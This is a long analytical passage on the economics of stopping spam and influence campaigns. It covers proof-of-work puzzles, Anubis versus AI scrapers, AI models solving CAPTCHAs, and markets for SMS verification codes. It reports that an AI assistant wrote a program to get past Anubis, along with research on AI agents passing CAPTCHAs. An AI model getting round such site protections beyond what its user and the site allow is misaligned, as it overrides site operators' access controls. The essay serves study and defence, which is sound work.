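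They first estimated how much legitimate email each computer sent. Published estimates for June 2004 implied about 47 billion spam emails and 25 billion legitimate ones a day, sent from some 260 million computers. About 40% of the legitimate email came from mailing lists, which they exempted because a list can't solve a puzzle for every subscriber. That left about 60 legitimate emails a day per computer.

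Next they calculated how long a puzzle must take to make spam unprofitable for someone who buys computers to send it. A $500 machine that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection bring the total to about a dollar. At the going rate of 0.005 cents an email, a spammer would cover that with 20,000 emails a day, so a puzzle of 4.3 seconds would be enough to remove the profit. But with fewer spammers, prices would rise. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents an email, and advertisers could afford that again. If three recipients in 100,000 bought, a profit of $33.33 per sale would cover the fee, and some sellers of fake medicine made more than $57. At 0.1 cents the spammer breaks even at 2,000 emails a day, so the puzzle has to take 43.2 seconds.

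The headroom is 2,000 divided by 60, or about 33. However, a spammer would buy fast machines, while honest senders use whatever they own, and even the fairest puzzles then available took four times as long on a slow machine as on a fast one. That reduced the headroom to about 8.

Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic to assume that spammers wouldn't pay for their computers, and supposed that they used a million hijacked machines. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email, or 250 million messages a day, would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. That requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per message, which reduces the headroom to about 4.

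Averages don't show how much email the heaviest senders send, so the study looked at one weekday's email from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. It left out 150 customers with viruses, spammers using their machines or faulty settings.

| How they set the limit | Emails per machine per day | Time per puzzle | Headroom | Honest customers over the limit, by day | Honest customers over the limit, by hour |
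|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam must lose money on bought machines | 2,000 | 43.2 s | 8 | 0.62% | 5% |
| A million hijacked machines may send only 1% spam | 250 | 346 s | 4 | 1.56% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machines run all day and night, while many people turned on a computer just before they wrote their emails. A limit of 2,000 a day is 83 an hour, and 250 a day is about 11. (Laurie and Clayton give the two hourly percentages in the opposite order, which must be a mistake, since a tighter limit can't affect fewer people.) Some of the heavy senders ran mailing lists and might have avoided the puzzle, but the rest included businesses that needed to write to their customers.

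Later evidence weakens one of these calculations but not the other. The 43.2 seconds depends on a price of 0.1 cents an email, and Storm's pharmacy spam earned less than a hundredth of that. At Storm's revenue, a machine that costs a dollar a day has to send 127,000 emails a day to break even, so a puzzle of 0.7 seconds would have made it unprofitable. With the same fourfold allowance for slow computers, the headroom rises from 8 to about 530. Proof of work might therefore have worked well against spammers who bought their own machines.

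But Storm ran on other people's computers, which could have solved the puzzles at no cost to the spammers. Hijacked machines in Asia sold for half a cent to a cent each. Even with a six-minute puzzle on every email, a machine that sent 250 emails a day would have earned about a fifth of a cent daily at Storm's revenue per email, and paid for itself within five days. The puzzle would have cut the volume of spam without making it unprofitable. In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton (2018) wrote, "Basically the bad guys have more computers than the good guys".

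### Making suspicious senders pay more

Several researchers tried to rescue the idea by making the puzzle fairer or by giving different senders different puzzles.

Processors vary greatly in speed. Laurie and Clayton noted that ten seconds' work for a fast PC could take an hour or more on a pocket organiser. Memory speed varies much less, so solving times differ less between computers when a puzzle makes them repeatedly fetch data from memory. The function in Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003), *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, ran only about four times slower on a 233 MHz set-top box than on a 3.06 GHz workstation. Such puzzles remove the advantage of special-purpose chips, but they don't stop senders from using stolen computers. Laurie and Clayton had also already counted these puzzles in the headroom of 8.

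In 2006 Debin Liu and Jean Camp of Indiana University proposed giving easy puzzles to known, well-behaved senders and hard ones to newcomers and anyone caught sending spam. The journal version, Liu's *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), cites a security company's figures that more than 95% of email from previously unseen addresses was malicious, so giving newcomers hard puzzles would affect few honest people. In a simulation where a filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest email, sending a spam email took an average of 349 seconds of computer time, compared with 52 for an honest one.

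That meets Laurie and Clayton's target for spammers, but spammers would spend less than seven times as long on each email as known senders. At 52 seconds per email, an organisation that sends 10,000 emails a day would need about six computers running day and night. Liu also considered requiring no computation from known senders, in which case strangers would spend more than 400 seconds on each email.

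John Levine, who reviewed the proposal for CircleID, a website about the internet industry, objected that spammers would look up the reputations of the machines they had hijacked and send from the good ones, just as they already switched machines to get around blocklists. The owners of those machines would then face six-minute puzzles. One reader replied that ordinary home computers wouldn't have built up a reputation good enough for mass sending, and that the few machines with such a reputation belong to companies able to protect them. That answers part of the objection, but the defence would then depend mainly on the reputation system.

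Paul Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* (2007) proposes a scheme that does without reputations. The receiving server runs its ordinary spam filter on each message and demands about an hour of computer work for any that look like spam. If the filter is right 99.9% of the time, honest senders do the work for 0.1% of their emails, an average of 3.6 seconds per email, and spammers do nearly a thousand times as much. A sender whose message is wrongly flagged can do the work, rewrite the message or ask the recipient for an exemption, whereas an ordinary filter may throw the message away. Each spamming machine could send 24 emails a day. Gardner-Stephen estimated that ten million machines would send 24 million spam emails a day, but the correct product is 240 million, about one for every two people he assumed were online.

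The thousandfold gap comes entirely from the filter. The ratio of the average computer time spent on a bad message to that spent on an honest one equals the share of bad messages the filter challenges divided by the share of honest messages it challenges. At 95% accuracy, the ratio is about 20. If a propagandist's posts read much like everyone else's, and the filter challenged a tenth of the propagandist's posts and a twentieth of the others, the ratio would be 2.

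Laurie and Clayton had expected proposals of this kind. They wrote that a puzzle on every email would at least be simple, whereas schemes that excuse some senders would be very complex and fragile. Levine reported Dwork's agreement that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable, but Clayton, who debated spam with Dwork at a conference in 2004, remembered only optimism from her. Microsoft worked on a version called Penny Black, but it didn't catch on. According to Clayton, nobody had implemented the two-price scheme by 2018.

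### Puzzles for web visitors

Proof of work has returned as a defence for websites. Tor is a network that can hide the locations of both users and sites, and its hidden sites are known as onion services. Since 2023 it has let these sites require visitors' computers to solve a puzzle during a flood of traffic. The puzzle gets harder as the load rises, much as Back suggested for overloaded servers in 2002, so visitors' computers do almost no extra work at quiet times.

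Anubis, by the developer Xe Iaso, protects websites from scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, in many cases probably to train AI models. Before letting a visitor in, it makes their browser find a number that gives a hash starting with a set number of zeros, usually four in hexadecimal, which takes 65,536 tries on average. The browser then receives a small file that gives it access, by default for a week. The page visitors see while they wait, *Making sure you're not a bot!* by Iaso's company Techaro, describes the scheme as a compromise modelled on Hashcash and a "placeholder solution" until the company can recognise automated browsers by other means.

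Anubis seemed to work very well at first. When GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, installed it on its code server, only about 3.2% of requests got through, Slashdot reported in March 2025. But the puzzle takes too little computing time to explain that result. In *Anubis* (2025), Ormandy measured about two million hashes a second on a virtual machine that Google provides free. At that speed, one machine would need about six minutes to get a week's access to all of the estimated 11,508 sites using Anubis. Most scrapers probably failed because nobody had yet programmed them to solve the puzzle.

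That advantage didn't last. By August 2025 scrapers had learned to pass Anubis at Codeberg, a code-hosting community in Berlin, according to Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*. The best-documented case is kernel.org, which hosts the source code of Linux. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the site, installed Anubis at a difficulty of four zeros. By 2026 the site had moved to five, and Ryabitsev reported that bots were solving that too. Six would have left the site usable only by "extremely patient people". In August, Anubis and some extra screening were removing about 45% of requests. Ryabitsev estimated that roughly seven million bot requests a day still got in, but called this a guess because the bots look like real browsers.

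Other figures from the same month are somewhat better. Borisov's *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* reports that Anubis stopped about two-thirds of the six million daily requests for pages describing individual changes to the code. It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power* reports that only about 2% of those requests probably came from people. Ryabitsev (2026) calculated in *Creepy crawlies* that 14 processor cores were still used only to prepare these pages for scrapers, which took more computing than all legitimate use of the site.

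Copying the main Linux repository one page at a time uses 280 hours of kernel.org's processor time, or about 0.7 seconds a page. A scraper with a purpose-built program can solve the five-zero puzzle in about 0.02 seconds and use the pass for a week. Kernel.org therefore does about 35 times as much computing to serve one page as the scraper does to get access to all of them. Dwork and Naor had insisted that there be no such discount for quantity.

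Some scrapers avoid the puzzle. Magnus Viernickel, who works on the Haskell programming language's code server, found in August 2026 that one bot was getting through unchallenged because Anubis's list of known bots spelled its name with a capital P and the bot didn't. In about a day it had used 1.4 million internet addresses, many of them apparently home connections, so limits on each address would have achieved little against it.

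The puzzle is hardest on people with slow devices. In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria (2026) estimated how long the same work takes in a purpose-built program and in a web browser.

| Zeros required | Tries on average | Purpose-built program | Web browser | Wait the visitor notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 130 milliseconds | 1–5 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 milliseconds | 2 seconds | 5–15 seconds |

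The hundredfold difference is a rough assumption about typical speeds, but others reported the same pattern. A user told Ryabitsev that a laptop once took more than three minutes to get into kernel.org, while somebody had posted a program that did the work in a tenth of a second. The Haiku operating system project reduced its difficulty to four after people with weaker computers complained, according to the forum thread *Fighting bad bots*. Text browsers, screen readers and newsreaders that can't run JavaScript can't get in. Zakaria ran into Anubis when an AI assistant tried to read a kernel mailing list, and the assistant wrote a program to get past it.

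Not all of these failures apply to messages. A commenter on flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis* argued that puzzles make more sense against spam, because a spammer has to solve them for a huge number of failed attempts, while a scraper gets the content it wants nearly every time. A stamp attached to each message also can't be reused the way a week-long pass can. A persuasion campaign is closer to spam than to scraping in both respects.

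### The sum for a persuasion message

Suppose a campaign rents a processor core for two cents an hour, which is near the cheap end of cloud prices. Back's 20-digit postage for a million emails would have taken four and a half years to compute in 1997. At Zakaria's speed, one core would take about six hours, which would cost 12 cents. On the slower machine Ormandy tested, the same work would cost about $2.80. Both amounts are below the $7.86 that Storm earned per million emails, so the postage would no longer stop Storm.

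The table shows what stronger puzzles would add to each message and how long an honest sender would wait. One column is for an honest sender whose device is four times slower than the campaign's, which is about the smallest gap a memory-bound puzzle can achieve. The other is for the hundredfold gap between a web browser and a purpose-built program.

| Puzzle | Campaign's computing time | Cost per message | Honest wait, 4 times slower | Honest wait, 100 times slower |
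|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six zeros, the level kernel.org avoided | 0.34 s | $0.000002 | 1.3 s | 34 s |
| Laurie and Clayton, bought machines | 43.2 s | $0.00024 | 3 min | 72 min |
| Laurie and Clayton, hijacked machines | 346 s | $0.0019 | 23 min | 9.6 hours |
| Enough to stop a campaign with a break-even cost of half a cent | 8 min | $0.0026 | 32 min | 13 hours |
| Enough to restore the cost of writing by hand | 22 hours | $0.44 | 3.7 days | 3 months |

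The fourth row shows the small-model campaign from the opening section, which already costs $0.00237 a message for text and accounts. Making that campaign too expensive to run would force an honest person with a slower device to wait half an hour for each post under the fairest kind of puzzle. People might accept that wait for an occasional email that can go out overnight, but not for a reply in a conversation.

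Solving the six-zero puzzle that kernel.org avoided would cost a campaign of ten million posts about $19, or about $440 at the speed Ormandy measured. Laurie and Clayton's harder puzzle would cost about $19,000, which is still little for a government that once paid 44 cents a post.

Few campaigns would need to rent computers. Ten million posts is an enormous number for an influence operation, but spammers send far more. A million hijacked machines could send ten posts each in less than an hour, even with the 346-second puzzle. Laurie and Clayton's limit of 250 messages a day per machine worked on spam because each machine would otherwise have sent 47,000.

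The limit wouldn't much affect a smaller operation either. The network of 686 accounts that Linvill and Warren found on X posted about 130,000 times in nine months. Solving a 346-second puzzle for each post would have taken 12,500 hours of computing. Two rented cores could have done that in the same nine months for about $250.

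## CAPTCHAs: the falling price of passing as human

Proof of work makes senders use computer time, so it does little against anyone with plenty of computers. A CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart) instead sets a task meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photographs that contain a bus. Websites use CAPTCHAs to guard actions that a program could otherwise repeat thousands of times, such as opening email accounts or posting comments.

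If software couldn't pass CAPTCHAs, every fake account would need a few seconds of a real person's attention, but that would be a barrier only if those seconds cost something.

### What a solution cost in 2010

Some of the team that had infiltrated the Storm botnet later studied the trade in solved CAPTCHAs. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) argued that a CAPTCHA is more an economic barrier than a technical one. An attacker gets it solved the cheapest way available and goes ahead if what it protects is worth more than the solution costs. A site should therefore compare the market price of a solution with the value of what it is protecting.

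The researchers bought CAPTCHA solutions from eight commercial services over about four months and signed up as workers at two job sites. Customers' software sent a CAPTCHA image, and a worker, often in China, India or Bangladesh, typed the answer. The median reply took 14 seconds, and 86–89% of answers were right at all but one of the services. Retail prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand solutions.

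The workers got much less. In 2007 advertisements offered up to $10 per thousand puzzles, but by 2010 some workers were earning $0.50. At 12 seconds a puzzle, that is 15 cents an hour, about a tenth of the lowest wage Musser found for Russian propagandists.

At $1 per thousand, a CAPTCHA adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of an email account. A spammer who earned as much per email as Storm did would recover that after about 127 messages. Motoyama and colleagues, who rounded the figure to 100, concluded that a CAPTCHA didn't have to be unbreakable as long as the site stopped each account before it had paid for itself. They suggested saving more expensive checks, such as a code sent by text message, for that point, so that most honest users would never see them.

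### Why hired labour beat software

Software solvers existed in 2010, but Motoyama and colleagues thought defenders had largely beaten them. They imagined a service deciding whether to pay $10,000 for a program that solves one kind of puzzle 30% of the time. At $0.50 per thousand solutions, the same money buys 20 million solutions from human workers. The program would have to make more than 65 million attempts to produce as many before the site changed its puzzle.

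With viruses and spam, the attacker produces new variants and the defender has the harder job of recognising them. CAPTCHAs reverse the roles, because the site can easily produce a new kind of puzzle and the attacker has to work out how to read it. A sudden change in the share of correct answers also suggests to the site that someone is using software.

The history of two solvers supports this. Xrumer, a $540 program for spamming web forums, could solve the standard puzzles of several major forum packages in late 2008. The packages changed their puzzles, and by 2010 it could still solve those of only one package. By then, its author had connected it to services that employ people to solve the puzzles. The other solver targeted reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used puzzle service. On its release in December 2009, it solved 18% of the puzzles then in use, and within six weeks reCAPTCHA had changed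 them again.

Six weeks was probably too short for a $10,000 program to pay off. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the whole industry could solve about a million puzzles a day, and the most common type of puzzle made up 26% of the work at one job site and 43% at the other. A program that took over all the work on that type would have needed roughly seven to eleven weeks to replace 20 million hired solutions and so cover its cost. The owner of one solving service told them that automated solving was "a big waste of time".

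### Solvers that cost nothing to develop

The argument relied on the assumption that an expert would have to write a new program for each new puzzle. General-purpose AI models that can interpret a picture and follow a written instruction don't need one.

In 2025, Teoh, Lin and colleagues presented Halligan, a solver that used GPT-4o. It solved 60.7% of challenges across 26 types of CAPTCHA, at 2.4 cents each. Someone who wanted to pass a new kind of puzzle no longer had to spend $10,000 first. But that price was 24 times the lowest retail price for human labour in 2010, so a bulk buyer still had reason to hire people.

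Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, avoided the charge as well by running free models on an ordinary laptop. They tested the models on live reCAPTCHA sessions, including login pages in everyday use, and passed 463 of 500 (92.6%). In an offline test, the models got only 58% of one kind of puzzle and 43.5% of the other exactly right. They did much better on the live service, which lets a visitor try several puzzles and seems to accept answers with small mistakes. A successful session took a median of three puzzles and 57 seconds.

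The table compares these prices. Its price for Oedipus, another research solver from 2025, comes from the survey of earlier work in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026). The AI assistant is Claude, which Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested with only written instructions.

| Way of passing | Success rate | Price per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Hired workers, 2010 | 86–89% at most services | $0.001–$0.02 |
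| Halligan, 2025 | 60.7% across 26 types | $0.024 |
| Oedipus, 2025 | 63.5% on reasoning puzzles | $0.03–$0.13 |
| AI assistant, 2026 | 95.5% on separate photographs, 50.5% on one photograph cut into squares | $0.15 and $0.27 |
| Free models on a laptop, 2026 | 92.6% of live sessions | No charge |

"No charge" excludes the cost of the computer. Counting failed sessions, Sivakorn and Gottlieb needed about 104 seconds per pass. On a processor core rented at two cents an hour, that would cost about 0.06 cents, somewhat less than the cheapest human solution in 2010. It would cost more on a larger machine, and less if one machine ran several sessions at once. Five hundred sessions are also weak evidence of what would happen at half a million, when Google would have far more traffic in which to spot a pattern.

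The other half of the 2010 argument was that a site could change its puzzle before a solver paid off. Salman and Bicakci simulated a year in which a site altered its images every month to defeat their solver. The first alteration cut the accuracy of the solver's main component from 83% to zero, but the solver adapted without human help, as it did after every later change. The simulated site only disguised the same kind of picture puzzle and never introduced a new kind. Still, adapting to each change in 2010 would have required an expert programmer, while this solver needed only some computing.

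A sign-up CAPTCHA that costs a tenth of a cent to pass adds $0.00002 to the cost of each message if a campaign posts 50 messages from each account. Generating a 40-token post with a small model costs about the same.

### The puzzles that held out

In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven model configurations on 18 types of CAPTCHA. On most types, such as choosing the picture of a particular animal, they expected a successful solution to cost less than ten cents. On six types it cost 10 to 100 times more.

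The price rises because the attacker also pays for failures, just as a spammer pays for the emails that a filter stops. Limits on retries help too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that solves 40% of puzzles passes 78% of the time within three tries, while one that solves 10% passes only 27% of the time.

The six types required a solver to point to an exact spot, click icons in order, compare areas or angles, choose the right patches of a picture, or count. Models often described the answer correctly in words and then clicked in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues drew four recommendations for websites from this:

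- Ask for a precise location instead of a choice between a few pictures.
- Add some counting or simple arithmetic.
- Combine several such demands in one puzzle, so that a single mistake fails it.
- Test the result on people and change it regularly.

They tried this on the animal puzzle by asking the solver to click every visible eye. GPT-5, which had solved over 95% of the original puzzles, solved none of the new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 23%.

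Models could soon solve most of the six types. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to spring 2026 on new puzzles of the same types, along with a small model trained for the study on such puzzles. The next table gives GPT-5's results in COGNITION beside the best result in CaptchaArena. The puzzles differ between the studies, and COGNITION had only about 20 of each type, so small differences mean little.

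| Puzzle | GPT-5, 2025 | Best model, 2026 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a rotation | 0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Click icons in order | 10% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Place a dot at the end of a path | 15% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Pick the largest area | 20% | 60.6% | 97.5% |
| Add up dice | 0% | 22.5% | 83% |
| Select patches containing an object | 30% | 12.5% | 73.5% |

The trained model did best on rotations, ordered clicks and areas, and it is small enough for an attacker to run without paying a provider. Given five tries, a version of it passed the largest-area puzzle 93% of the time. The two types that still work as defences are also the two that people fail most often. On patches, more than a quarter of human attempts fail.

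Zhang and colleagues didn't test the models of autumn 2026 on these six types. The closest evidence is *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). They describe older CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved, and built 125 harder puzzles about three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa round a corner. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3%, and people solved 94.1%. At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra solved 83.2% in a single run.

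Ding and colleagues also classified 380 failures by the three strongest models. Over half came from misreading the picture, and none came from clicking in the wrong place. CAPTCHAs that require precise pointing, which Wang and colleagues recommended to websites a year earlier, therefore probably offer little protection against these models.

The program that generates a new kind of puzzle can also produce training data for attackers. A site needs such a program because attackers could memorise the answers to a fixed set of puzzles. When Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 solved examples from their own generators, its score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. An attacker would first have to copy the site's generator, unless the site uses a published one.

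### Hired workers set the ceiling

If a site found a puzzle that no software could solve, attackers would go back to hiring people, so the price of passing would rise only to the price of labour, which Wang and colleagues put at 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle. The strongest models already cost close to this. In Ding and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra used 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, which would cost about 1.3 cents at its successor's price of $40 per million tokens, not counting the cost of reading the screenshots.

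An account that costs two cents and delivers 50 messages adds 0.04 cents to the cost of each message. The small-model campaign in the opening section would remain profitable, since it costs 0.24 cents a message and breaks even at half a cent. A two-cent puzzle on every post would stop it, but honest users would also have to solve one for each comment.

A site could try to exclude hired workers instead. In one experiment, Motoyama and colleagues spelled out numbers in different languages and asked workers to type the digits. Even in English, five of the six services they tested answered only 38–62% correctly, and the sixth got 5%. One solving service was already using a language test to keep out Western customers, asking them to type the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic. A forum for speakers of a small language might once have kept out foreign workers this way. Motoyama and colleagues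 didn't know whether anyone could produce enough such questions without turning away genuine users. A language model that reads the language can now answer them.

### What the puzzles cost honest people

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve a total of 14,000 puzzles of the kinds then in use. Distorted text took them roughly 9 to 15 seconds, and picture grids about 15 to 26. More participants quit partway when the puzzles were part of creating an account than when solving puzzles was the whole task. Because participants were paid, the study can't show how many customers a shop would lose, but some would presumably leave a sign-up form sooner than someone paid to finish it.

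Harder puzzles take people longer. In Ding and colleagues' test, three of the researchers tried the spatial puzzles themselves, needing 33 seconds on average and still failing 6% of them. They are probably better at this than most visitors to a website.

For someone whose time is worth $15 an hour, a 20-second puzzle costs about eight cents. A bulk buyer in 2010 paid a tenth of a cent for the same solution, so the cost asymmetry favoured the attacker, with the honest user paying about 80 times as much. This matters little for someone who solves one puzzle and keeps the account for ten years, but it matters a lot if a site responds to better solvers by showing puzzles more often.

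### Scores in place of puzzles

Websites have been moving away from puzzles for some time. Google's reCAPTCHA examines a visitor's browser, cookies and browsing history and gives the session a reputation. In the second version, people with a good reputation tick a box and go straight through, and everyone else gets a picture puzzle. The third version runs in the background and gives the site a score from 0.0 for a suspicious visitor to 1.0 for a likely human. The site decides what score to accept.

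This suits most people, who never see a puzzle, while an attacker has to buy a history that looks like a real person's, which takes time to build, much like a domain's reputation for email. But when a score is too low, many sites still fall back on a picture puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb consider that fallback the weakest part of the system, since a bot that fails the behavioural check gets a second test that it can usually pass. Their 92.6% came entirely from such sessions. Removing the fallback would close that route, but people with low scores would then have no way to prove that they are human.

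People can get low scores too. To make sure that reCAPTCHA always showed them a puzzle, Sivakorn and Gottlieb used a new browser each time, with no browsing history and no Google account. A person who clears their cookies or avoids signing in to Google for privacy reasons looks much the same, so they get more puzzles than people whom Google can recognise. Google also has to collect information about people to recognise them.

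Checks on the device can reduce the need for browsing history. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, let an iPhone or Mac show a website that it is a genuine Apple device without revealing which one. People with old computers or unusual software can't offer this kind of proof. Privacy also limits how well such a check can prevent mass sign-ups, because a token that hides which phone sent it hides whether the same phone opened the last hundred accounts, unless the issuer keeps count.

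Another approach checks how a visitor solves the puzzle as well as the answer. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, gave AI agents ten types of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of them. When the researchers also checked whether the clicks and drags fitted a genuine attempt, which they could do for eight of the types, its success on those eight fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under these checks, with 45%. The researchers designed the checks themselves, and nobody had yet trained the agents to pass them. Anubis also looked strong before scrapers learned to solve its puzzle.

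Better detection of software can also block the AI agents that people now use to book tickets, fill in forms and compare prices. Song and colleagues regard CAPTCHAs as a boundary that such agents must cross to act for their users, and Zhang and colleagues point out that one failed puzzle can stop a whole task. A check for human behaviour can't separate an agent ordering its owner's groceries from one opening its thousandth account, because neither is human.

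Price separates honest users from spammers a little. Someone who wants an assistant to finish a purchase could afford the 15 to 27 cents that Claude's solutions cost Sivakorn and Gottlieb, while a spammer who earned as much per email as Storm did would need to send at least 19,000 emails to recover it. But spammers don't have to use an expensive assistant or follow its rules. Ding and colleagues told every model that it was allowed to solve the CAPTCHAs in their test, and Gemini 4 Argon still refused in five of its attempts. An honest agent that refuses has to hand the puzzle back to its owner.

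## Phone verification and proof of personhood: the price of a fake account

A CAPTCHA takes a few seconds to solve, so a hired worker can solve hundreds a day. Phone numbers are harder to get in bulk because a phone company has to issue each one, the customer usually has to pay for it, and some countries require an identity document. Most large platforms therefore ask new users for a number, and some also charge for a verification badge on the account.

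### What a text-message code proves

In SMS verification, a platform checks that a new user has a working phone number by texting a code to it. The user then enters the code in the sign-up form. The platform stores the number with the account, so it can limit each number to one or a few accounts and can ban the number when it bans the account.

Phone verification takes most honest people less than a minute because they already own a phone. A campaign that wants 1,000 accounts may need 1,000 numbers. If numbers were scarce, the check would burden the campaign far more than it burdens honest people.

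But the code only shows that somebody could read a text sent to that number at that moment. Sellers sell this access using SIM farms, banks of many SIM cards that receive codes or send messages in bulk. The buyer chooses a platform and a country, and the seller rents out a number for a few minutes and uses software to pass on the code. The seller can then rent the same number to someone signing up on another platform. Anton Dek, who studies this market at Cambridge, says in the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the price of the card on apps in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and profit from all the others.

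Platforms that allow several accounts per phone number make each account cheaper still. *Identity Amortization* (2026) calculates the saving from prices that Thomas and colleagues published years earlier for Google accounts: 14 cents for a single code, and 14 to 42 cents for a SIM card bought in bulk. If a card costs K and n accounts share it, each account costs K/n. Even a 42-cent card is cheaper than buying codes once four or more accounts share it, and with five accounts per card, each costs 2.8 to 8.4 cents. The paper uses these old prices to test its method, so they don't show what accounts cost today. By the same formula, halving the number of accounts allowed per phone number doubles the operator's cost per account. This would inconvenience few honest users, since most need only one or two accounts.

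Some websites publish free, disposable phone numbers and display every text that arrives, so anyone can use them. Nearly 80% of the messages examined in *Your Code is 0000* (2023) contained a one-time code, and the use of these numbers to create fake accounts had grown from thousands of messages a year in 2018 to millions. Google, Facebook, banks and governments were sending codes to them. Platforms can read these websites as easily as spammers can and could block the numbers, but the study found no effective protection.

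### A year of prices

Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues presented the first systematic measurements of this market in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). Their Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The team found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and considered the ten busiest. Software collects prices and the number of codes in stock from four of these at a time, and the team keeps others in reserve.

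These are asking prices, because nobody outside the market sees the sales. According to COTSI's own *Methodology*, the averages on its website also give more weight to sellers with more stock, so a seller with many unsold codes counts for more than one whose codes sell out quickly.

The table gives the average price of a code across platforms for the year to July 2025. The last two columns show this price divided by the two account lifetimes used earlier, 50 messages and the 190 messages that accounts in Linvill and Warren's network averaged.

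| Country of the phone number | Price of a code | Cost per message, 50 per account | Cost per message, 190 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 9.9 cents | 2.6 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | 6.5 cents | 1.7 cents |
| United States | $0.26 | 0.52 cents | 0.14 cents |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 0.20 cents | 0.05 cents |
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.16 cents | 0.04 cents |

An operator may also have to pay for an email address, a solved CAPTCHA and an internet connection that doesn't look suspicious, so an account costs somewhat more than its verification code. Even so, every price in the table is far below the $22 per account that would restore the cost of writing by hand.

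The Japanese and Australian prices are high enough to stop the small-model campaign described in the opening section, which breaks even at half a cent a message. The American price would just about stop it if accounts lasted 50 messages. But the operator chooses which country's number to use. Someone who wants to reach Japanese readers on X can register with a British number for ten cents, so Japan's strict rules raise the price of Japanese numbers but do little to protect Japanese readers.

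Dek and colleagues attribute the price differences between countries to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID to buy one. According to Min's *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (2025), they want governments to regulate SIM cards and enforce ID checks. Their explanation is plausible for Japan and Australia, but ID rules alone can't be enough to raise prices. Russia and Indonesia also require identity details to register a SIM card, and Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* lists both among the cheapest countries, at ten cents or less. How strictly shops apply the rule and whether anyone checks for a person who registers 500 cards probably matter more than whether the rule exists.

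### Why WhatsApp costs ten times as much as X

The differences between platforms are also large. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives these worldwide averages:

| Platform | Average price of a code |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

(Cambridge's announcement gives the eight-cent price to "Meta", but Meta also owns Instagram and WhatsApp, which cost more.)

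WhatsApp and Telegram can show other people a user's phone number, which begins with a country code. A stranger who claims to live in Leeds but writes from an Indonesian number looks odd. An operator who wants to reach British users therefore needs British numbers, even if another country's are cheaper. A Facebook account doesn't show its number, so an account registered in Russia can comment on an American election without most readers noticing.

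Stricter vetting may also explain part of the gap. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's authors, told Reuters that messaging apps might check new accounts more carefully, while X was "quite lax compared to others". WhatsApp says it also screens users by technical and behavioural signals. On the index's dashboard, an American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and eight cents for X, an almost 40-fold difference for the same kind of SIM card.

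Platforms can raise the price of a fake account by refusing some kinds of phone number. The researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts with bought codes and succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. They attributed much of the difference to virtual numbers, which businesses can buy by the thousand from internet telephone services. These numbers often carry data that identifies the service, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company is much harder to distinguish from a real customer's. If the buyer pays for failures too, an eight-cent code that works 21% of the time costs 38 cents per account, and one that works 90% of the time costs nine. Blocking virtual numbers has little effect on honest users, apart from those who rely on an internet phone service.

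### Prices before elections

Dek and colleagues also looked for signs of political campaigns in the price data. They tracked prices for eight platforms over the 30 days before each of 61 national elections held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. The price of a code rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the country about to vote. They found no link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

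The paper attributes the rise to influence operations that need local numbers on the two apps where the number is visible. That explanation fits the pattern well, but the data cover only prices and stock levels and don't identify the buyers. Ordinary scammers might be busier around elections, and parties' own marketers could also be buying accounts. Sellers might have fewer codes to offer if phone companies or platforms tighten their checks before a vote. Because the averages depend on stock, they can also rise when the cheapest codes sell out, even if no seller changes a price.

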